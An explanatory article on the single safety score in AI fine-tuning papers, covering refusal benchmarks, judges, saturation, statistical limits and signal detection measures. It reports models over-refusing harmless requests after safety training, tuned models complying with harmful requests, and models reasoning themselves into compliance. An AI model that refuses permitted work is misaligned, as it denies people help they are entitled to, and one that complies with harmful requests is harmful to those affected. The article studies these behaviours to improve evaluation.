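# The single safety score in AI fine-tuning papers and what it hides

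## What is the safety number in a fine-tuning paper, and why report just one?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller dataset, usually to make the model better at one task or to give its answers a certain style. A paper that proposes a new fine-tuning method (a method paper) has to show that the model improved at something, such as arithmetic or legal questions. Some method papers also report a safety number, such as the share of harmful requests the tuned model refuses. If that number is about the same as before tuning, the authors or their readers conclude that the method did no harm.

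### The training that comes before the number

Developers build a chat model in stages. The first, pre-training, teaches the model to predict text in a very large collection of documents. This gives the model most of its knowledge but doesn't teach it to reliably refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models at this stage and found that they answered between 25% and 34% of harmful requests, averaged over several tests.

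Safety training usually comes afterwards. Developers train the model on example conversations in which the assistant refuses harmful requests. Often they then train it on preferences. People or another model compare pairs of responses, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which a company hosts a model that has already been through safety training and a customer uploads examples from their own field for a second, lighter round of tuning. RLHF is expensive, so nobody repeats it after that round, and the provider in effect assumes that the model will still refuse what it was trained to refuse. Researchers writing a method paper do much the same on a small scale. They tune a released model (the starting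 model) on a public dataset and compare the result with the original.

The second round is cheap largely because of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists mostly of big tables of numbers, its weight matrices. LoRA leaves these fixed. For each matrix W that the researcher selects, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to the original:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

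Here r, the rank, is the narrow dimension of the two thin matrices, and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W is a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The memory saved lets a small group with a single graphics card tune a model with several billion weights.

Refusals do not come into any of this. In its ordinary form, fine-tuning minimises the following quantity:

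$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The y's are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the example answers, N is the number of tokens, x is the question, and π is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. Training raises those probabilities. If every example is school arithmetic, no term in the formula depends on what the model does when someone asks for help with a burglary. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, infer that a behaviour the data never mentions can drift during training.

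*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) provides some direct evidence of the drift inside a model. It identified directions in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B that are associated with refusing, and measured how strongly harmful requests activated them during tuning. The activation fell steadily while the model answered more of the requests. However, the experiment used ten harmful training examples, so it shows the effect of deliberate damage and is only weak evidence of what happens when a model is tuned on arithmetic.

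### From a list of requests to a percentage

To test whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, researchers give it a set of requests to which the only safe response is to decline. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) call such a set a refusal benchmark in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They use SORRY-Bench, which has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from hate speech to unqualified medical advice. AdvBench, an older benchmark, has 520 requests.

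The researcher gives each request to the tuned model and records the response, typically one per request. The researcher must also choose settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Fraser and colleagues found that the papers behind different safety benchmarks had used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0. Response length also matters. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a paper on repairing tuned models, sets no length limit on the grounds that a cap would bias the measurement.

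Next, a judge labels each response. The simplest judge is keyword matching, in which a short program counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". Other judges are classifiers trained for the purpose, people, or a general language model with written instructions. Different judges make different mistakes. The instructions given to a language model can also differ in important ways, even within one paper. For several benchmarks in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), the judging model sees only the response, not the request, and must reply with one word, "refusal" or "accept". For another benchmark, HarmBench, it sees both, and its instructions count an attack as successful even if the response merely "does not clearly refuse".

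The last step is an average. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) gives the keyword version as a formula:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{number of responses containing a refusal phrase}}{\text{number of requests in the benchmark}}$$

If 494 of 520 responses contain a refusal phrase, the refusal rate is 95%. That figure means little without the starting model's score under the same settings, because a model that was poor at refusing before tuning will still be poor at it after a harmless method. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) explicitly separates the effect of tuning from how safe the model was at the outset. It tunes two versions of Llama-3-8B on 7,473 school arithmetic problems and scores both on the same AdvBench requests before and after.

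### Why attack success rate is not always 100% minus refusal

Many papers report the attack success rate (ASR) instead of the refusal rate. ASR is the share of harmful requests that the model answered, according to a stated judge and within a stated number of attempts. The name comes from jailbreak research, where someone is attacking the model, but the requests in a method paper may just be plain harmful questions.

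With keyword matching, ASR is 100% minus the refusal rate. Hossain and colleagues, for example, count any response without a refusal keyword as a successful attack. Other papers report 100% minus ASR under a different name, such as Zhao and colleagues' "safety score". That definition is reasonable, but the score equals the refusal rate only if the judge checked for refusals.

If the judge scores harm instead of matching refusal phrases, the refusal rate and ASR may not add up to 100%. In the example above, 26 of the 520 responses contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching gives an ASR of 5%. Suppose only 10 of these give real help with something harmful, and the other 16 are vague, wrong or off topic. A harm judge would then give an ASR of 1.9%, and the two rates would add up to about 97%. They can also add up to more than 100%. If 40 of the 494 apparent refusals open with an apology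 but then supply the help anyway, the harm judge counts 50 harmful responses. ASR rises to 9.6% while the refusal rate stays at 95%, for a total of about 105%.

Counting refusals can both overstate and understate harm. According to *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), many implementations treat any non-refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that begins with warnings, justifies answering "for educational purposes" and ends by giving harmful details with caveats. A check for refusal phrases could easily count that response as a refusal. Compliance and harmfulness can even move in opposite directions during one training run. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that a small Llama model complied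 more and more while its measured harmfulness fell.

Asif and Amiri report an ASR of 1.25% and a refusal rate of 98.74% on AdvBench for their method on one model, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. A third column, "%H5", shows 22.6%. The label appears to mean the share of responses that got the worst score, 5, on a harmfulness scale. If so, a judge found serious harm in more than a fifth of responses from a model that supposedly refused nearly everything, and a reader who saw only the ASR would miss this.

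The attack success rate (ASR) and the refusal rate also may not add up to 100% when a study tries each request more than once. Jailbreak studies sometimes try a request many times and count it as answered if any attempt succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once for about 40% of requests, while the refusal rate over single responses would still be 95%. So an ASR from a jailbreak paper may not be comparable to one from a method paper.

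### Where the practice came from

In 2022 Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Papers on fine-tuning still cite it, including one by Zhao and colleagues and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). The 2022 paper's title names two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, which need to be measured separately because a model can be perfectly harmless by refusing everything. A method paper's task scores already measure something like helpfulness. That leaves harmlessness, and refusing bad requests is probably the easiest part of it to count.

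A year later, AdvBench provided a way to count. Zou and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a paper about automatically breaking through safety training, and *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* traces keyword-based ASR to the same work. A phrase list was reasonable for that purpose. An attack study compares one model with and without the attack, and an attack worth publishing tends to change the rate by tens of percentage points, so rough labels are good enough. Method papers now use phrase lists to show that a rate has hardly changed, which is harder.

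*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) gave researchers the reason to measure safety after fine-tuning. As Fraser and colleagues summarise it, Qi's group fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, which are general collections of instructions and answers with no harmful purpose. On average, both models gave more harmful responses afterwards. The group also produced a second way to measure safety, a list of harmful requests called HEx-PHI. A language model usually judges the responses to these requests, scoring each from 1 to 5.

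Other groups soon found the effect elsewhere. Fraser and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues, who saw it after tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and Li and colleagues, who saw it in that model and three others after tuning on Alpaca. To investigate the cause, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, had a small Llama model write new answers, and then tuned that same model on them. This did far less harm than tuning on the original answers, which suggests that unfamiliar content or format in the data causes most of the harm and that the mechanics of LoRA or of compressing the weights cause little of it.

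The effect is real, but *CSULoRA* (2026) found it inconsistent across datasets and training settings. In Heimann and Jacob's tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after tuning on GSM8K, but only 49.6% after tuning on Alpaca with the same recipe. A Qwen model of the same size did refuse fewer harmful requests after tuning on GSM8K. Researchers therefore have to measure the damage for their own model and data, because they can't infer it from another paper or from how harmless the data looks.

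### What some 2026 papers report

Three recent papers focus on capability and report safety as a single number. In one, Heimann and Jacob propose changing the loss formula to give more weight to the few tokens that carry a new fact. Most of the paper is about teaching models housing law and drug doses, with a short section on safety near the end. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 95.5% of harmful requests before tuning on GSM8K, 81.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 85.7% after fine-tuning with their version.

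They also report how often the model refused harmless requests. That rate fell too, from 19.8% to 7.3% under ordinary tuning. The gap between the two rates, a rough measure of whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, shrank by only two points. Most of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from the model refusing less often in general. The change still matters for misuse, because the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 4.5% to 19%.

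*Spectral Unforgetting* presents a method for restoring abilities that a model lost during fine-tuning. The repair uses no safety data, so the paper's safety figures are a side check. Ren and colleagues study whether the gains from existing training on long chains of mathematical reasoning spread to other subjects, and do not propose a method of their own. They use one safety benchmark, HEx-PHI.

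Papers that propose safety-preserving fine-tuning should be considered separately because they claim to improve safety. Two examples are *CSULoRA*, a LoRA variant that tries to keep each update close to a safe one, and *RefusalGuard*. *RefusalGuard*'s main test, which uses those ten harmful training examples, is much harsher than anything in an ordinary method paper. Plain LoRA ended with ASRs between 67.5% and 75% on the paper's three benchmarks. The table shows how the first four papers measured safety.

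| Paper | Main subject | Requests | Judge | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heimann and Jacob | Capability | One harmful set, one harmless set | A language model | Five random seeds |
| *Spectral Unforgetting* | Capability | HarmBench, plus StrongREJECT and the harmless half of XSTest | GPT-4o; GPT-4o-mini for StrongREJECT | Greedy decoding |
| Ren and colleagues | Capability (a study of existing training) | HEx-PHI | GPT-4.1; only a score of 5 counts as a success | None given for HEx-PHI in the set-up, against 3 or 10 samples for several reasoning tests |
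| *CSULoRA* | Preserving safety | AdvBench | List of refusal phrases | One seed |

Of the four papers here, the only one about safety uses the crudest judge and a single seed, which is a little odd. Four papers are too few to show whether that is usual.

In other papers, the single number is an average over many tests. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which studies how individual training examples influence a model, runs nine safety benchmarks, each with its own judge, and reports the mean. The technical report for the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) similarly reports an average that includes refusal of harmful requests, accuracy on a test of social bias, and errors on a test of hazardous knowledge. These averages measure more than AdvBench alone, but they make it hard to tell which results account for a one-point change.

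Nobody appears to have counted how many method papers report a safety figure, or how those that do arrive at it. The examples above illustrate the practice but don't show how common any version of it is. In a related count, *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed the publications that accompanied 29 leading model releases and found a quantitative safety evaluation in 16 (55%). Of those 16, 11 relied at least partly on private test data. The percentage does not carry over to method papers, because a company launching a flagship model has different reasons to discuss safety, and different resources for it, than an academic with a new variant of LoRA.

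### The case for one number

The first reason to report a single refusal figure is cost. Fraser and colleagues observe that fine-tuning experiments usually run only once because computing is expensive. Any extra test uses hardware that researchers could use for other work. Generating five hundred responses and checking them against a phrase list takes little computing and no human labour, and even a commercial judging model adds only a few hundred short queries per benchmark. A fuller set of safety tests, with people reading the responses, would cost more than many researchers could justify for a side question in a method paper.

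A common number also lets readers directly compare refusal rates across papers that use the same starting model, requests, settings and judge. So far, this is often difficult in practice. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 recent methods for preserving safety and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method shared. They counted only methods designed to preserve safety, so ordinary method papers may be better or worse. Either way, the remedy would be more agreement on which number to report, which would not come from each paper choosing its own long list.

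The safety score is most useful for detecting severe damage. Heimann and Jacob's Llama model went from refusing nearly every harmful request to refusing half. On a list of 400 requests, for instance, the choice of requests would give a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, far smaller than a drop of nearly fifty. A fallible judge or an unlucky seed would not explain such a drop either. A large drop is therefore good evidence that something went wrong, but an unchanged score is weaker evidence that nothing did, even though most researchers who propose new methods would like to use it that way.

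Sometimes a safety test added as a side check changes a paper's conclusions. Ren and colleagues were investigating whether training on mathematical reasoning helps with code and science. It did, given enough training and a strong enough model. But on HEx-PHI, their one safety benchmark, the attack success rate (ASR) rose substantially in all three models they tested. It rose much less when they removed the long reasoning from the same training examples. They then looked for responses in which the model argued itself into complying. These made up 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without the long reasoning, and 67.3% after training with it. Ren and colleagues now write in their abstract that "reasoning improves while safety degrades", but without HEx-PHI they would have had only the improvement to report.

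If papers didn't report a single safety number, they would likely report none. Of the 29 model releases in the *SafetyPrompts* review, 13 had no quantitative safety evaluation, and the publications for some of them, including Mixtral and Command R, did not mention safety at all. Those are model launches, not method papers, but in either case a reader without a safety figure can't tell whether the model refuses anything. A refusal rate on AdvBench, despite its faults, would at least show that.

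## Can the score still tell one model from another?

A benchmark can tell models apart only if their scores differ. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close together to rank reliably and those scores are near the highest anyone has reached. On each of 60 text benchmarks, they compared the gap between the first and fifth highest scores with the statistical noise. On 29 of them, the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

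That count is based on a generous allowance for noise. The paper's formula for the standard error uses the square root of the number of questions where the textbook formula uses the number itself, so a test of 520 requests counts as if it had about 23. The sample also consists of tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills, so "about half" is not an estimate for refusal benchmarks, for which there is more direct evidence.

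### Near the ceiling on AdvBench

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chat models on the 520 AdvBench requests. Two of the models are reasoning versions of others on the list. The first round used no attack and no protective instructions, and a trained classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe. The second round repeated the test with every request wrapped in six known jailbreaks. The counts in the third column were calculated from the paper's percentages.

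| Model | Safe, plain requests | Unsafe responses out of 520 | Safe, jailbreak versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 0 | 79.0% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 99.8% | 1 | 84.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.8% | 1 | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 5 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 97.3% | 14 | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 27 | 35.4% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B, reasoning on | 75.0% | 130 | 42.1% |
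| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 54.8% | 235 | 21.7% |

Six of the eight models gave safe responses to at least 94.8% of the plain requests, and the top four were within one point of each other. On the jailbreak versions, the same six models' scores span 51 points. The order also changes, as Qwen-7B-Chat had the only perfect score on the plain requests but came third on the jailbreak versions.

AdvBench scores still easily distinguish DeepSeek-7B-Chat from other models, so whether the benchmark is saturated depends on which models a researcher compares. But the models that method papers usually start from score near the top. One of them, Llama-2-7B-Chat, dates from 2023, so some models had little room to improve on AdvBench almost from the beginning.

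Companies have run into the same problem with their private tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the company's standard refusal test saturated and says it "no longer provides a useful signal" of incremental changes. Tests that include harmless requests can also saturate. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which draws on responses from 81 models, marks that 450-item benchmark as saturated.

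### A benchmark with room left

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), released in July, is a refusal benchmark designed to stay up to date. Its predecessor, AIR-BENCH 2024, sorted harmful requests into 314 narrow categories taken from government rules and company policies. The new version adds a program that searches 16 government and policy sources for new rules. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, picks out clauses that name a testable harm, and a person reviews them. The first run added 21 categories, including theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks.

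GPT-5.4-mini also writes the requests, eight per category, each in the style of a different invented person. A larger model critiques the drafts for clarity of intent and realism, and five of the eight are kept. The program then writes a second version of each that opens with an appeal to authority, and translates both versions into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

Naphade tested 14 models on two requests per category in four languages, or 2,680 requests. GPT-5.4-mini was also the judge, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. A model's score is the average. A score of 0.60 could mean that a model refused 60% of requests and fully complied with the rest, or that it refused 20% and gave partial or evasive answers to the other 80%.

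GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both the old prompts and the new ones because the companies' moderation filters blocked every request before it reached the models. The scores therefore don't measure how the two models behave and aren't evidence of saturation. Researchers who fine-tune an open model on their own hardware have no such filter, so these two results are irrelevant to most method papers.

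The other twelve models ranged from 0.17 (Mistral Large) to 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5). Scores also varied between categories. On requests to sow social division, eleven of the twelve scored 0.94 or more. On automated decision-making, none scored above 0.21. Scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.56 on advice in heavily regulated industries, and from 0.00 to 1.00 on fraud. A category does little to rank the models if they all pass or all fail, so much of the separation comes from categories like fraud. However, each of the 335 narrow categories has only eight requests, so scores for small groups of these categories are rough.

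The older prompts were not saturated either. On AIR-BENCH 2024, with the same judge, the twelve models ranged from 0.30 to 0.90. Age alone therefore doesn't explain why AdvBench is nearly saturated. AdvBench mostly consists of blunt requests for obviously bad things, which safety training has covered well.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose that a model answers a fraction p of harmful requests of some kind. The chance that it refuses n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

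$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model gives no harmful responses to n test requests, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate of harmful responses is about 5.8% for 50 requests, 3.0% for 100 and 0.6% for 520. For quick estimates, 3 divided by n is close enough.

A model with a perfect score on 50 requests might still answer one in every 18. Even on 520 requests, two models can both score perfectly when one fails five times as often as the other. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would do so about 7% of the time.

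The formula assumes that the requests are independent. A list with many rewordings of the same few ideas carries less information than its length suggests. If 520 requests carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the bound would again be 5.8%. The bound also applies only to requests like those on the list. Qwen-7B-Chat gave no unsafe responses on AdvBench, which puts its failure rate on plain requests below about 0.6%, but it gave unsafe responses to 21% of the jailbreak versions.

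Scores just below perfect are no easier to compare. Say that model A refuses 99 of 100 requests and model B refuses 97. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{100} + \frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{100}} \approx 0.020$$

or 2.0 percentage points, the same size as the gap itself. A 95% interval for A's advantage runs from about −2 to +6 points. It may be easier to think about the four failures. If someone dealt four failures at random between two equally safe models, the split would be 3–1 or more lopsided about 62% of the time.

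Both models saw the same requests, so they can be compared request by request. This is a sharper comparison, but it still doesn't show that A is safer than B. In the best case for A, the one request it answered is also among the three that B answered. The models then differ on two requests, both in A's favour. If the models were equally safe, two differences would both favour the same model half the time by chance.

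### Can a saturated test still work as an alarm?

A good objection to this is that a method paper only needs to find out whether tuning made its own starting model worse, not to rank the best models. A model at 99% has plenty of room to fall. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) makes this argument for the company's own tests of harmful and harmless requests, which it calls "nearly saturated" but still helpful for finding "clear regressions".

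A drop of a given size is easier to detect in a model that starts with a refusal rate near 100%, because the standard error is smaller there. On 520 requests, the standard error is about 2.2 points when the true rate is 50%, but only 0.4 points when it is 99%.

Suppose the starting model refused every request on the list and the tuned model answers k of them. If tuning had no real effect, each of those k differences would be equally likely to favour either model, so the chance that all k favour the same model would be 2 × (½)ᵏ. This first falls below 5% at k = 6, however long the list is, so the tuned model must answer at least six requests for the test to detect a drop. The last column of the table gives the true failure rate at which the tuned model would have an 80% chance of answering six or more.

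| Requests | Six failures as a share of the list | Failure rate the test would usually catch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | about 15% |
| 100 | 6% | about 8% |
| 520 | 1.2% | about 1.5% |

When measured on all of AdvBench, the safety score is quite sensitive to a loss of plain refusals. It would detect a collapse like the one Heimann and Jacob saw after tuning on Alpaca, and it would usually detect a fall of two or three points from a near-perfect start. With a sample of 50 or 100 requests, which saves computing, a fall of five points could easily be mistaken for noise.

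A real problem confined to one subject is harder to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) seems to contain an example. According to an online summary, *Section 8*, Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. On a list of 520 requests, the same overall rates would give about 11 failures for Mythos Preview and 4 for Opus 4.6. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten, and many method papers would report it as "no change".

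The safety score is least useful for detecting damage that plain requests don't reveal. The closest the AdvBench table comes to a before-and-after comparison is Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning on, the safe rate on plain requests falls from 99.0% to 97.3%, or from 5 unsafe responses to 14, which readers might overlook. On the jailbreak versions, it falls from 75.6% to 52.0%. Turning on a reasoning mode is not fine-tuning, so this doesn't prove that fine-tuning has the same effect. But it shows that a model can become much less resistant to jailbreaks while its score on plain requests barely changes.

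A score that only detects large losses of safety can't show improvement, which matters for papers on safety-preserving fine-tuning. If two methods both end at 99% on AdvBench, the scores show that both avoided a large loss of plain refusals, but not which method is safer.

### What to use instead, and what it costs

The simplest change is to use more requests. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more items were less saturated, whereas keeping the test data private made no clear difference (though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private). A longer list reduces noise, but it can't make an easy test informative. Anthropic wrote a harder set of harmful requests, with less explicit bad intent, and generated 5,000 for each of 14 policy areas. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.18% of them and Opus 4.5 to 99.28%. With so many requests, that gap of 0.1 points was statistically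 significant, but Anthropic read the responses and found no meaningful difference in safety.

That set was also meant to be harder, but all four models tested still scored above 98%. OpenAI instead built its test from realistic conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that error rates on such a set do not represent average traffic. A 10% failure rate on it therefore doesn't mean that the model mishandles a tenth of harmful requests in ordinary use.

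Choosing prompts by failure is a particular problem for method papers. If researchers keep only the prompts that their starting model got wrong, the tuned model will tend to look better even if tuning did nothing, because some of the original failures were bad luck. If they keep only the prompts that it refused, the tuned model will tend to look worse, because some of those refusals were also luck. They can avoid both biases by choosing prompts that are hard for other models.

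Harder tests eventually become too easy as well. OpenAI has dropped two of its tests for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions to hijack a model, because recent models scored at or near the maximum. GPT-6 Astra already scores 99.99% on one of the newer tests OpenAI now uses, which checks whether a user can override a developer's instructions.

Refreshed prompts, as in *AIR-BENCH Live*, keep the subject matter and change the wording. Naphade ran the 14 models on the English prompts from both versions, with the same judge and scoring. The new prompts lowered scores by only 0.06 on average, but the rankings changed a good deal. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and from second place to seventh among the twelve unfiltered models, while Llama 3.3 70B rose slightly and moved from ninth to fifth. A model that does much better on the old wording may have trained on the old prompts,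 but there are other possible explanations. *SSP-Bench* (2026), another benchmark that generates new prompts, found a closer match overall. The average of several fixed refusal tests had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the new benchmark, where 1 would mean an identical order. For single tests, the correlation ranged from 0.68 down to about zero.

In each case, scores become harder to compare with those in older papers. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores in earlier system cards directly with its latest ones, because policies, graders and datasets have all changed. Anthropic's figures show how much such changes can matter when scores are near 100%. Opus 4.6 scored 99.64% in its own card in February and 99.27% in the comparison published with Mythos Preview in April, after the company had added and regrouped categories. That 0.37-point drop is about seven times the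 gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the February card. When a benchmark keeps updating itself, two papers can also name the same test but use different prompts, so they would need to state the version.

Changing benchmarks hurts a method paper less than it may seem. Its main comparison is between the tuned model and the starting model, and researchers can still make that comparison if they run both models on the new benchmark. They lose the comparison with other papers' numbers, but that was already unreliable because papers rarely share the same datasets, settings and judge. They can keep some of that comparison by also running AdvBench, which requires another 520 short responses per model.

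## Does a higher refusal rate mean a safer model?

A model that replies "I can't help with that" to every message would have a 100% refusal rate and an attack success rate (ASR) of zero on AdvBench or any other list of harmful requests. It would also be useless, as Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. On a list that contains only harmful requests, it would get the same score as a model that recognises and refuses every harmful request but helps with everything else.

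In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated robot that looks after patients. They took the 17 models that most often went along with harmful instructions and added reminders to act responsibly. With the reminders, MedGemma-4B refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. Yet all 17 models still broke medical ethics rules in at least 71.9% of their responses to harmful instructions. The refusal and violation rates come from different scoring instructions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a model can evidently refuse nearly all harmless instructions without becoming safe.

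### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal means refusing a request that has a safe and helpful answer. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the examples of a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for.

To measure over-refusal, researchers need harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built XSTest for this purpose. Some of its requests are safe but contain alarming words, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. The others are unsafe and included for contrast, so a model that reacts only to the words will get many of one kind or the other wrong. One set-up of Llama 2 replied that the balloon question was "not meaningful" and didn't answer it. Röttger's group concluded that models are too sensitive to certain words and phrases.

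OR-Bench uses an automated process to write its borderline requests, which allows the full collection to include about 80,000. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page covers a small public sample, with 150 harmless requests and 150 toxic ones, and gives results for 26 older models. A model earns a point for each harmless request it answers and each toxic request it refuses. A model that refuses everything would score 0.50, and so would a model that answers everything. Llama-2-70B and Claude 2.1 both scored 0.50. Readers need separate refusal rates for harmless and toxic requests to know which way a model errs.

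Over-refusal scores also depend on which harmless requests a test uses. *SSP-Bench* generated its own borderline requests and compared the resulting rankings with those from older tests. The rankings agreed fairly well with OR-Bench's (a rank correlation of 0.60) but did not agree significantly with XSTest's (−0.16).

### Training a model to refuse too much

Gupta, Shah and Zhang wanted to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more resistant to jailbreaks. They took 5,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts, and had the model answer each one 64 times. Three classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful. The model never responded harmfully to 2,607 of the prompts, and it responded harmfully every time to five. The researchers ranked the remaining 2,388 by how often the model gave a harmful response.

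They then used LoRA to train the model on the hardest half of the 2,388 prompts, with one of the model's own safe responses as the example answer for each. For comparison, they trained other copies on either a random half or the same number of plain harmless prompts. The table shows results on separate test prompts. The third column gives two figures because there were two sets of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

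| Training prompts | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-style prompts | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless | 12.8% | 32.4%, 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, plus harmless jailbreak-style | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |
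| Random half, plus harmless jailbreak-style | 7.9% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on the harmful prompts alone cut ASR from 11.5% to 2.1–3.1%, but refusal of harmless jailbreak-style prompts rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. The model had largely learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. The effect was stronger on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, where ASR fell from 20.1% to about 1% and refusal of the same harmless prompts rose from 14–22% to 90–94%. Both results would look like a great success to a reader who saw only the ASR.

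Adding an equal number of harmless jailbreak-style prompts to the training data partly reversed the over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues say that the mixed versions offer strictly better trade-offs, but that is too strong because these versions also have a higher attack success rate (ASR). On the 8B model, mixing reduced over-refusal on these prompts by 29 to 49 points and raised ASR by 3 to 5 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the model is for.

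These were attempts to make a model refuse more, whereas the usual worry about a method paper is that tuning makes the model refuse less. The copy trained on plain harmless prompts is closer to that case. It became somewhat worse at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose on all three safety tests, from 1.1% to 6.8% on ClearHarm for example, and its refusal of harmless jailbreak-style prompts rose by 8 to 10 points. A test with only harmful requests would not have shown the second change. The paper lists a single random seed, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

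### Combining the two rates

Suppose that model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 22% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and 3%. Model A has the higher refusal rate, but it may just be quicker to refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from the readiness to say "yes". Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals with two formulas:

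$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(98%) is 2.05 and z(22%) is −0.77.

The formulas assume that every request produces some level of suspicion in the model, which refuses if the level is above a cut-off. Suspicion follows one bell curve for harmless requests and another, further to the right, for harmful ones. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, gives the position of the cut-off, and a lower c means that the model refuses more readily. For the two models,

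$$d'_A = 2.05 - (-0.77) \approx 2.8, \qquad d'_B = 1.28 - (-1.88) \approx 3.2$$

So B is better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it refuses fewer of the harmful ones. If the theory's assumptions hold, moving A's cut-off to match B's 3% refusal rate on harmless requests would lower A's refusal rate on harmful ones to about 83%, below B's 90%. With its cut-off moved to match A's 22% rate on harmless requests, B would refuse about 99% of harmful ones, slightly more than A's 98%.

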